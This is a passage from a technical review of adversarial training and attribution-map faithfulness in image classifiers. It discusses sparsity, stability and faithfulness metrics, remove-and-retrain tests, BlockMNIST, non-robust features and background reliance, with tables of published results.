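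Bhusal and colleagues compared the sparsity, stability and faithfulness of explanations from standard and adversarially trained networks. They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 1,000 test images per dataset that all their networks classified correctly. For each dataset, they also tested a third network that combined adversarial training with a smoothing step, which blurs the channels of an early layer and adds the result to the original channels.

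They measured sparsity with the Gini index. Sort the absolute scores of a map with d pixels from smallest to largest, and let φ(k) be the kth score. The index is

1 − 2 · Σ [φ(k) / ‖φ‖₁] · [(d − k + 0.5) / d]

The sparsity index is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 when one pixel out of many has the whole score. Adversarial training raised the index of plain-gradient maps from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette. A sparse map is easier to read, but the index does not measure whether the remaining pixels are the right ones.

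Input-side stability is how similar the map stays after someone adds random noise to the image, provided that the predicted class does not change. Bhusal and colleagues measured it with structural similarity, a standard comparison of local patterns in two images. They explain why training should matter by means of a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function. The gradient is H′(w·x)·w, so moving from x to x′ changes it by at most

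(largest value of |H″|) · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

Halving the weights cuts this bound to a quarter, but it also halves the size of the gradient when the slope H′ stays the same, so the relative change falls only by half. In the experiments, adversarial training made maps more stable under random noise, and the smoothing step helped further. Levine and colleagues found almost no such gain, but they used targeted perturbations rather than random noise.

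Output-side stability compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. Bhusal and colleagues used a measure called relative output stability:

the largest value, over nearby images x′, of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ ÷ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

Here φ is the map, z is the list of logits, and the division by φ(x) is pixel by pixel. The nearby images must keep the same predicted class, and a small constant replaces the divisor if the logits barely change. Lower values are better, and adversarial training raised the measure in all six comparisons. For plain gradients it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette. Smoothing reversed part of the increase.

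Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a drawback of adversarial training, since the explanation can change while the output hardly does. But the formula could produce the same result without the maps becoming less stable. Adversarial training is meant to keep the outputs steady, which tends to make the divisor smaller. If a map changes by the same relative amount in both networks, but the logits move by 0.5 in the standard network and 0.2 in the robust one, the robust network's value is two and a half times as high. In the one-layer model, for small changes, the movement of w·x appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the measure doesn't reflect reduced sensitivity to the input.

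Sparsity has a similar effect. A pixel whose score rises from 0.001 to 0.002 contributes as much to the relative change as one whose score rises from 1 to 2. Adversarial training increases the number of scores near zero, so tiny fluctuations in unimportant pixels can dominate the result. Reporting the changes in the map and the logits separately would help, as would measuring the change in the map relative to the map's total size.

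### Trust and faithfulness in the same networks

Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, a version of Deletion that replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates based on the neighbouring pixels instead of a flat colour. This leaves fewer of the sharp contrasts that disrupt a network's predictions. The score is the average fall in the network's output as the most important pixels are removed, so higher is better.

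| Dataset | Plain gradient: standard / robust | Integrated gradients: standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.40 |

The adversarially trained network scored higher than the standard one in three of the six comparisons, the same in one and slightly lower in two. Bhusal and colleagues say that such networks "typically" score higher, which somewhat overstates these results. Only two of the gains are clear, both for integrated gradients, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. The scores have no error bars, so a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence that one network is better.

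The adversarially trained network in the ImageNette comparison was also barely robust. Under a PGD attack, it classified only 12.2% of images correctly, compared with 1.6% for the standard network and about 10% for random guessing among ten classes. Its accuracy on clean images was 70.8%, down from 96.3% for the standard network. Strong resistance to attack therefore doesn't explain its higher score for integrated gradients. The other two adversarially trained networks were far more robust, with accuracies under attack of 67.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 54.3% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is surprisingly high if the attack used the training budget of 0.1, which is more than six times the budget for which Tsipras and colleagues report 57.8%.

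Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated the maps. Each saw plain-gradient maps for ten Fashion-MNIST images and ten CIFAR-10 images, without knowing which network had produced them. They rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification based on it.

| | Standard | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained with smoothing |
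|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When participants saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed version easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained one and 15% the standard one. Some described the adversarially trained network's maps as sharper but incomplete.

Adversarial training raised trust by about one point out of five. For the same attribution method and datasets, the faithfulness score fell by 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST and rose by 0.03 on CIFAR-10. These scales are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the maps became much more convincing without becoming much more faithful. People also placed more trust in the adversarially trained networks' classifications even though those networks were less accurate. They classified about 80% of clean test images correctly on both datasets, compared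 with about 90% for the standard networks.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would first equalise the networks' confidence, for example by dividing all the logits of the more confident network by a constant that makes its average confidence match the other's. This changes none of its predictions and only rescales a plain logit-gradient map, so any resulting improvement in the standard network's Deletion score would be due to confidence alone. Another option is to use a measure based on correlation. Some of the measures Guo and colleagues describe correlate the total attribution in a set of features with the change in output after removing that set. Halving every change in output would not affect this correlation.

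Networks matched on average confidence still react differently to damaged images. Each network therefore needs its own baseline, with pixels removed in random order, and the test should use several ways of filling the gaps. Measuring accuracy instead of probability does not avoid the problem. If a network scores the correct class only slightly above another, removing almost any part of the image may change its prediction, which can make a poor map look good.

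The comparison should also show that a map describes its own network and not merely the object, which Srinivas and Fleuret's pixel-replacement test could not show. Testing each network with the other network's map, and with a plain outline of the object, would help show this. If a robust network's own map scores higher than both the outline and the standard network's map, that is much better evidence of faithfulness than a high score alone.

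The attribution method's settings also need attention. Nourelahi and colleagues tuned the masking methods separately for each network. Meaningful Perturbation, one of these methods, worked best with 10 optimisation steps on every adversarially trained network and with 400 or 500 on the standard ones. Using the usual settings for both kinds of network would have put the robust ones at a disadvantage.

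The choice of images can also bias the result. Restricting the test to images that every network classifies correctly makes the curves comparable, but it excludes the mistakes that an auditor may most want to understand. With the ImageNette network, it excludes at least 29% of the test images. Results for misclassified images should appear separately and state whether the maps explain the predicted class or the correct one. Each network also needs several training runs, since Margeloiu and colleagues found that maps can vary with the random seed.

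Finally, a study should check robustness with a strong attack. Nourelahi and colleagues report that the AdvProp networks classified 69% and 74% of images correctly under a seven-step attack, roughly double the 36% for the ResNet-50 trained only on adversarial images. The advantage might be smaller under a stronger attack. Even with all these controls, removing pixels produces images unlike those the network was trained on, so some researchers retrain the network after removing them.

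### Data other than images

The three comparisons of robust and standard networks discussed here all concern image classifiers, mostly convolutional ones. Bhusal and colleagues say that transformers and larger datasets still need testing. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) argues that for other kinds of data, the features a robust model learns do not match human perception the way they often do for images, and that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. Cresswell makes this claim briefly, in a position paper that surveys earlier work, and does not base it on a new comparison.

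The explanations may not look as convincing for models whose inputs aren't images. A person can recognise a bird in a gradient map because the map has the same spatial layout as the photograph. The gradient of a model that assesses loan applications is a list of numbers, one for each item on the form, and has no outline to recognise. But the linear analysis of adversarial training doesn't assume that the inputs are images, so the same training could still reduce a loan model's dependence on weakly predictive items.

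Pixel-removal tests can be adapted more directly to other kinds of data. Guo and colleagues apply their ten measures to text and tables as well as images, removing words or table entries instead of patches of pixels. Choosing a replacement is still difficult, because a zero in a table may mean an income of zero rather than a missing value, just as a black pixel in a photograph of a match may mean darkness.

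## Tests with retraining and with known answers

A classifier may do worse on an image with missing pixels because the damage is unfamiliar rather than because those pixels were important. One remedy is to train a new network on the damaged images. Another is to build a dataset in which the researchers know which part of each image carries the label. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) did both in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, and their results are the strongest evidence that robust models' gradients are more faithful than standard models' gradients.

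### Removing pixels and training again

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the retraining method, remove and retrain (ROAR). The researchers rank the pixels of every image with an attribution map and blank out the top-ranked share in both training and test images. They then train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A large fall suggests that the map ranked informative pixels highly. The method can miss redundant features, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

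Retraining also makes robust and standard networks easier to compare. A network's confidence affects its Deletion and Insertion scores, but ROAR uses the original network only to rank the pixels, then measures the accuracy of the retrained network.

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, made this comparison with small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They ranked pixels by the loss gradient and ran ROAR alongside its counterpart, keep and retrain (KAR), which blanks out the least important pixels instead. Each score is the improvement over a random ranking:

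ROAR score = area above the accuracy curve for the map − the same area for a random ranking

KAR score = area below the accuracy curve for the map − the same area for a random ranking

Higher scores are better on both measures. Except for the KAR scores of plain gradients from ℓ2-trained networks, scores rose with the strength of the attack used in training and fell almost steadily as accuracy on clean images rose. The networks with the best-scoring gradients were therefore among the least accurate. Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes gradients reflect a network's internal representation better.

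They also offer the explanation that a standard network's decision boundary may tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that adversarial training may remove the tilt. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy dataset. Shah and colleagues object that the illustration could be misleading, citing a proof by Ilyas and colleagues that the corresponding statement fails in more than two dimensions.

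### Comparing the two ends of the ranking

Shah and colleagues test an assumption that they label (A): pixels with larger gradients matter more to the model's prediction than pixels with smaller ones. ROAR looks at only one end of the ranking, so they compare both. They define the predictive power of a selection of pixels as the best accuracy that a network of a given architecture can reach when it is trained and tested on images showing only those pixels. Their measure, DiffROAR, is then

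DiffROAR(k) = predictive power of the top k% of pixels − predictive power of the bottom k%

If new networks reach 60% accuracy with the top tenth of the pixels and 45% with the bottom tenth, the score is 15 points. A positive score supports the assumption, a negative score contradicts it, and a random ranking averages zero. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a standard or robust network on the original images, and rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
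2. Choose k, and select the top k% and the bottom k% of the pixels in each image.
3. Make two versions of the training and test sets, one showing only the top pixels and the other only the bottom pixels, with zeros everywhere else.
4. Train a new network of the same architecture on each version, and subtract the second test accuracy from the first.

Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting, with k from 5% upwards. They used four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes).

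| Dataset and network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, fully connected | Above zero | Above zero, and 10 to 30 points higher than standard at k = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | About the same as a random ranking for most k | Above zero |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Below zero for k under 40% | Above zero |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet18 | Below zero for k under 40% | Above zero |

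A score below zero means that a new network learns more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. On all four datasets, training with a larger perturbation budget, in either the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm, raised the robust networks' scores.

The gap between robust and standard networks also appeared with other architectures. At k = 20%, DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG11 scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after standard training, and all three scored about 15 after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 6/255. Whether a standard network scores below zero therefore depends on its architecture, but the advantage of robust networks does not seem to.

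Ranking pixels by the loss gradient gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, so the shared logit term that Srinivas and Fleuret warned about cannot explain the gap on these datasets. Without retraining, however, standard and robust fully connected networks both satisfied the assumption, while the ResNets still differed.

### Information for a new network

A high DiffROAR score shows that a new network can learn the label from the top-ranked pixels, not that the original network used them. In the litter-box example, suppose a new network could reach 98% accuracy from the cat alone, 90% from the box alone and 50% from the rest of the photograph. A map that wrongly highlights the cat would score 98 − 50 = 48 points, while a faithful map, which highlights the box, would score 90 − 50 = 40.

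Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the new network learns the same features as the original. They cite evidence that networks with the same architecture learn similar features when trained separately. This evidence is less reassuring for robust models, because predictive power measures only accuracy on clean images, and the new network doesn't have to be robust.

The position of the visible pixels can also reveal the class. For example, a map might always rank the first pixel highest when the network predicts "dog" and the second pixel highest when it predicts "cat". A new network could then predict the original output just from which pixel is still visible. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that such leakage is significant for popular attribution methods on real data. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains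 that, with this leakage, the new network's accuracy no longer measures how much information the hidden pixels held.

Robust maps may be especially prone to this because they often trace the object, so the visible pixels form a silhouette. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the hidden pixels with random noise instead of zeros, but this doesn't remove the silhouette.

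ROAR scores also depend on how smooth a map is. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs. The new network reached 71% accuracy when they removed random single pixels, but only 28% when they removed one random rectangle. Neither choice depends on any model, yet the rectangle would get a far better ROAR score as an explanation. Blurring real attribution maps improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the network. In 2021, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had reported a similar improvement after smoothing one method's maps.

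Song and colleagues prove that a map can lose all information about the model and still score better on ROAR. In their example, an image has two pixels, and the first is the label. A map that ranks the first pixel highest for some models and the second highest for others carries information about the model. Replacing it with a map that always ranks the first pixel highest discards that information but improves the score, because ROAR then always removes the label.

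The bias towards smooth maps may explain part of the 2019 study's results. Kim and colleagues describe the gradients of ℓ2-trained networks as smooth, and those of ℓ∞-trained networks as sparse and discontinuous. Smooth maps cause pixels to be removed in patches, which damages the image more. That damage improves a map's score under ROAR but lowers it under KAR. This bias would predict the one exception to the upward trend, plain gradients from ℓ2-trained networks under KAR. Song and colleagues did not include adversarially trained networks, so the explanation is untested.

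DiffROAR is better protected against this bias. If a random smooth map is as likely to occur as its negative, its top and bottom pixels are interchangeable, so its average score is zero however smooth it is. But a smooth map that covers the object in every photograph would score well regardless of what the network computes. Shah and colleagues compare their results with random rankings and with linear models, whose gradients are the same for every image. Neither baseline can locate the object in a particular photograph, whereas a plain outline of the object would.

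### A dataset with a known answer

To find out what the original network relies on, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square pattern of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines, which carries no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

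Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting every pixel in the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. The digit must therefore determine the original networks' predictions. DiffROAR alone could not establish this.

The gradients of standard networks nevertheless marked both blocks, while those of robust networks marked only the digit. This held for ResNet18 and fully connected networks, for other pairs of digits, and for all ten digits. The robust networks' maps were evidently not just copies of the image's edges, because the null block also has strokes and such copies would have marked both blocks.

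Five other attribution methods, including integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion, also marked the null block in standard networks. Of the five, only layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the layers, marked it in robust networks, and only on ResNet18.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) found the same problem with integrated gradients in a standard BlockMNIST network that was 99.17% accurate. Editing the network using one corrected image greatly reduced the attribution in the null block, and accuracy remained at least comparable. Adversarial training is therefore not the only way to get a clean map on this dataset.

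### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues attribute the marks on the null block to feature leakage, meaning that a standard network's gradient also highlights places where evidence appears only in other images. To test this, they trained standard networks on a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top, and the gradients marked only the digit. They also ruled out noise left over from the random initial parameters as the cause, because the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than the initial ones and uncorrelated with them.

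In the control experiment, networks trained with the digit at the top were right only about 55% of the time when it appeared at the bottom, barely better than guessing. They had not learned to recognize digits there, and their gradients there were weak. A network trained on both positions has to recognize a digit in either one. Its strong gradient on the null block may therefore be faithful, because strokes of a digit in that place would change the score.

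The occlusion maps support this reading. Occlusion doesn't use gradients, but it also marked the null block in standard networks. This suggests that covering parts of the block changes the score, even if the change is too small to alter the prediction.

Shah and colleagues accept that standard gradients reflect such hypothetical changes, and call this natural in hindsight. They object that people use attribution maps to find the parts of an image that led to the prediction, so someone looking at this map could conclude that the null pattern was one of them. This is a fair criticism of how people read the map, but it doesn't show that the gradient is inaccurate.

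### The ten-coordinate example

A simplified version of the dataset makes it possible to calculate what each gradient shows. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and all the others are zero. The last five are never informative.

Shah and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers this case and a more general one with blocks of several coordinates and a little noise. It concerns a standard network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it reaches a classifier with the largest possible margin. According to the theorem, one such classifier has gradients of equal, non-zero size on all the coordinates where the signal can appear, and zero gradients on the rest. Its gradient therefore does not show which of the first five coordinates holds the signal.

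The classifier in the proof shows why. Apart from a constant factor, and as long as the sum stays between −1 and 1, it computes

standard score = 2 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅)

The five coordinates count equally in a sum, so the slope is the same for each.

For adversarial training, Shah and colleagues have only a conjecture about the best classifier. Again leaving out a constant factor, it is

robust score = sum over the first five coordinates of [ ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1) ]

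This classifier ignores any coordinate whose value is between −⅓ and ⅓. Its gradient is provably non-zero only on the coordinate that holds the signal. The table compares the two classifiers on a few inputs.

| First five coordinates | Standard score | Robust score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 2 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

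Both classifiers lose all their evidence when the first coordinate becomes zero, and both are undecided when the second becomes −1. They differ only in how they treat small values such as −0.2. For the input in the top row, the standard gradient is spread over all five coordinates. It correctly shows that a contrary signal in the second coordinate would lower the score, but not which coordinate currently holds the evidence. The robust gradient identifies the first coordinate, but doesn't show that a −1 in the second would cancel it.

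The example separates the question of which part of this input holds the evidence from the question of which parts would change the score if they changed. Assumption (A) does not specify which of these "matters to the prediction" refers to. The robust gradient answers the first question better, and the standard gradient is more informative about the second. Multiplying the standard gradient by the input would also identify the first coordinate here, because the others are zero, but this would not be enough in BlockMNIST, where the null block contains visible strokes.

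The conjecture needs correcting. Shah and colleagues propose the robust formula for ℓ∞ budgets close to 0.5, but with a budget of 0.45, an attacker could lower the first coordinate to 0.55 and set the other four to −0.45. The score would then be 0.65 − 4 × 0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong class. Units that ignore values up to 0.45 would withstand this attack and still produce a gradient on the signal coordinate alone, so the point about gradients holds. In their experiment, which used a budget of 0.35 and networks with 10,000 hidden units, the adversarially trained network's gradient did pick out the signal coordinate. They leave open how adversarial training has this effect in deeper networks.

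### Cues that people would not expect

BlockMNIST is also an easy case because the networks use the digit and a viewer expects them to, so a convincing map and a faithful one would look the same. The experiment with the letter "A" by Srinivas and colleagues has a similar limitation because the letter was a distraction that a good classifier should ignore. Neither experiment shows whether a robust model's map would highlight a misleading feature that the model does use.

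Researchers can test this by planting such a feature. *SPADE* (2023) fine-tunes trained networks to predict a chosen class when an image contains a small patch, called a Trojan patch. The rest of the image should contain almost no evidence for that class, so a correct map should highlight the patch. The map's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pixel from the patch above a randomly chosen pixel from elsewhere, so guessing gives 0.5. Because the score depends only on the order of the pixels, differences in the overall size of gradients do not affect it, which would be useful for comparing robust and standard networks.

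In a robust network, the planted feature has to be too large for the training attack to erase. A coloured square of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each of its 1,200 colour values by 0.5 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 17, far beyond a budget of 3. But an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 could completely remove a tint that changes each value by 4/255, so the network would have little reason to rely on that tint.

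Planting the feature does not prove that the network uses it, so the researchers would have to add the square to photographs of other classes, remove it from photographs of its own class, and record how often the prediction changes. They could then train several networks on image sets in which the square appears in, say, 50%, 80% and 95% of its class's images. If the maps are faithful, the attribution on the square should rise with the network's measured dependence on it. If a robust network's map stays on the object while its predictions increasingly follow the square, the map is plausible but unfaithful.

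A compact patch is still easier to locate than many real spurious features. For example, Dembinsky and colleagues used a tint over the whole picture as one of their shortcuts. The tint affects every pixel, so no ranking of pixels can show that the network is responding to the colour rather than to the shapes beneath it.

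## What standard models use that robust models do not

Adversarial training discourages a network from using evidence that would make it easy to attack, so a robust network and a standard one may reach the same answer from different evidence. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial dataset in which the two networks need not share any evidence.

### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

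Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The feature x₁ equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Every other feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, independently of the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all of them leaves the mean at 0.03y but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, so the sign of the average is right with probability

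Φ(0.03 / 0.01) = Φ(3) = 99.87%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The mean of their average becomes −0.03y, and accuracy falls to Φ(−3), or 0.13%. The same attack can only move x₁ from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
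| Sign of the average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Sign of x₁ | 95% | 95% |

A faithful explanation of the robust classifier's predictions attributes them to x₁, the only feature the accurate classifier ignores. Yet the two classifiers agree on 94.9% of clean examples, so frequent agreement is poor evidence that two models use the same features.

The best possible standard classifier computes the score 2.94·x₁ + 0.06·(sum of the weak features) and is right about 99.95% of the time. In its gradient map, x₁ would be 49 times as bright as any other feature, but reversing x₁ would change the prediction for only about 0.6% of examples. Someone who looked only at the brightest point would wrongly conclude that this classifier depends mainly on x₁, as the robust classifier does.

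Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier in this setting can have high accuracy on both clean and attacked examples. If a classifier gets a share δ of clean examples wrong, its accuracy under this attack is at most 19δ, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore cannot exceed 19% under attack. When the attack reverses the weak features of an example with a correct x₁, the result looks like a clean example of the other class with a wrong x₁, so a classifier that gets one of them right must get the other wrong. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

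Their linear classifiers on MNIST fit the earlier analysis of weak features, since only the standard classifier gave weight to pixels weakly correlated with the label. Standard training on the strongly correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

### Learning from changes that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that photographs also contain predictive but fragile evidence, and that standard networks use it. They define a feature as any function f of the image, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, a feature's usefulness is the average of y·f(x). Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has lowered y·f(x) as far as the budget allows. In the example above, the attack reduces the usefulness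 of x₁ from 0.90 to 0.84. It reduces the usefulness of the averaged weak features from 0.95 to −0.95, which makes their average a non-robust feature.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used PGD to alter each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class. Each altered image was then given the target's label. Changes to CIFAR-10 images were limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, so a photograph of a dog still looked like a dog but had a label such as "cat". New networks were trained on these images alone and tested on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

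In one version, the targets are random, so the visible content is almost useless for predicting the label. In the other, the target is always the next class in the list, so every dog has the label "frog". A network that learned from the visible content would call dogs in the test set frogs, and its accuracy would be close to zero.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet (nine animal classes) |
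|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The networks had therefore learned patterns that people could not see but that help classify real photographs. In the last row, they learned these patterns even though the visible content also predicted the training labels. But the accuracies do not measure how much of an ordinary network's performance depends on such patterns.

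Another experiment used inversion to filter the training data through a network. For each CIFAR-10 image, the researchers took a different, randomly chosen image, altered it to match the original's activations in the last layer before the logits, and gave it the original's label. Any feature that the network does not represent should then be unrelated to the label. The last two rows below show the results of ordinary training on the filtered images.

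| Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack of 0.25 | ℓ2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images filtered through a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images filtered through a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Models trained on images filtered through a robust network gained some of that network's robustness without adversarial training. The two filtered datasets gave similar clean accuracy, so most of the drop in accuracy compared with the original images probably comes from the filtering itself rather than from removing non-robust features.

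Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people while a network relies on non-robust features. If so, a method that tidies a standard network's attribution maps by assuming that explanations should look natural would hide evidence the network uses. The conclusion is a little too strong, because a written explanation could faithfully state in plain words that a prediction depended on a pattern too faint to see. It applies better to attribution maps, which are supposed to show the viewer something recognisable.

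### What the replies changed

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of replies to these experiments. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh showed that perturbations towards random targets can carry a little robust information, from which a new network gains some accuracy. This affects the 63.3% accuracy from random targets but not the 43.7% from targets that are always the next class, because in that case the robust features point to the wrong class.

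Wallace (2019, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled and found that it still generalised to the original test set. Wallace regards the perturbation experiments as a special case of learning from errors. If so, good accuracy after training on wrong labels does not by itself prove that the perturbations carried the information. However, training on unaltered images with next-class labels would teach a network to predict the next class every time, so the 43.7% accuracy is hard to explain without the perturbations.

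*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) is the most relevant reply for reading gradient maps. Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer to other networks and cannot teach a new network to classify well. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist alongside the ones they studied. Some of the apparent noise in a standard network's gradient may therefore be real evidence about the class, and some may be a quirk of that network. Adversarial training discourages both, so a clean map from a robust model does not show which of them was in the standard model.

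The definition of a non-robust feature is also loose. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) considers a feature that combines a robust, useful part with a fragile part that contains no information about the class. The combination still predicts the label, and an attacker can still reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues reply that their networks could not have generalised from such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features count as useful at all, since researchers extract them from networks trained on labels.

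### Why robust models may rely more on backgrounds

A spurious feature, such as a typical background, can be robust to small perturbations. Turning a meadow into a beach requires a much larger change to the image than the usual perturbation budgets allow, so adversarial training does not directly discourage a network from relying on the meadow. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can even increase this reliance.

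They analyse linear regression on normally distributed data, with core features that determine the output and spurious features that are merely correlated with them. If θ is the list of weights and σ² the ordinary mean squared error, the average worst-case squared error is

(1 − 2/π)·σ² + (√(2/π)·σ + ε‖θ‖)²

As with the linear classifier earlier, the norm is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attack and ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack.

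Suppose an object feature and a background feature both equal the label. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same score, but spreading the weight reduces the ℓ2 norm from 1 to 0.71. Training against an ℓ2 attack therefore favours using both features, because the attacker must divide a limited budget between them. The ℓ1 norm is 1 in both cases, so training against an ℓ∞ attack favours neither set of weights. But if the background feature is three times as large, a weight of one third on the background alone gives the same score and reduces the ℓ1 norm to 0.33. Real backgrounds predict the label less reliably, so training has to balance the smaller norm against a larger ordinary error.

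Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two architectures (ResNet18 and ResNet50), two norms (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) and five budgets per norm. One test used ImageNet-9, in which researchers had cut out objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The test measured the background gap, which is the fall in accuracy when the background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger gap than the standard network with the same architecture, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. For the ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, changing the background in this way reduced accuracy by 18.9% of its starting value, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

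They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained a new final layer for each network on images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Accuracy fell when the background did not match, and it fell further for all ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks than for the standard network. Only the final layer was new, so this test shows what the earlier layers make easy to use, not how the original ImageNet classifier made its decisions.

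A comparison using noise also gave mixed results for ℓ∞ training. Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the important region of an image or the rest, and compared the losses in accuracy. On the ten broad classes of RIVAL10, training with larger perturbation budgets made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. On the thousand classes of Salient ImageNet-1M, this happened only under ℓ2. They suggest that backgrounds differ less clearly among a thousand classes, so a smaller perturbation can make one background resemble another.

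The evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds is therefore good for ℓ2 training and weak for ℓ∞ training. It does not depend on attribution maps, because the researchers changed the images and measured the network's response. The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is reasonable for a background but not for the colour of an object. In some wider ResNet50s, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on spurious features, which the theory does not explain.

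A spurious cue can make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images by raising one colour channel by 0.25 across the whole image, usually red for five of the classes and green for the other five. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can undo only about an eighth of that shift. ResNet18s with ordinary training had higher accuracy under attack when the tint predicted the class more reliably, as long as the test images were tinted in the same way. A robust model can therefore depend on a cue unrelated to the object, and a faithful map of such a model should sometimes highlight the background.

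### How large the accuracy gap is now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In an April 2026 copy of its CIFAR-10 ranking, the top network classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. These accuracies are 87.14% and 44.04% for the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues' work, and 94.78% and 0% for the standard network on the list.

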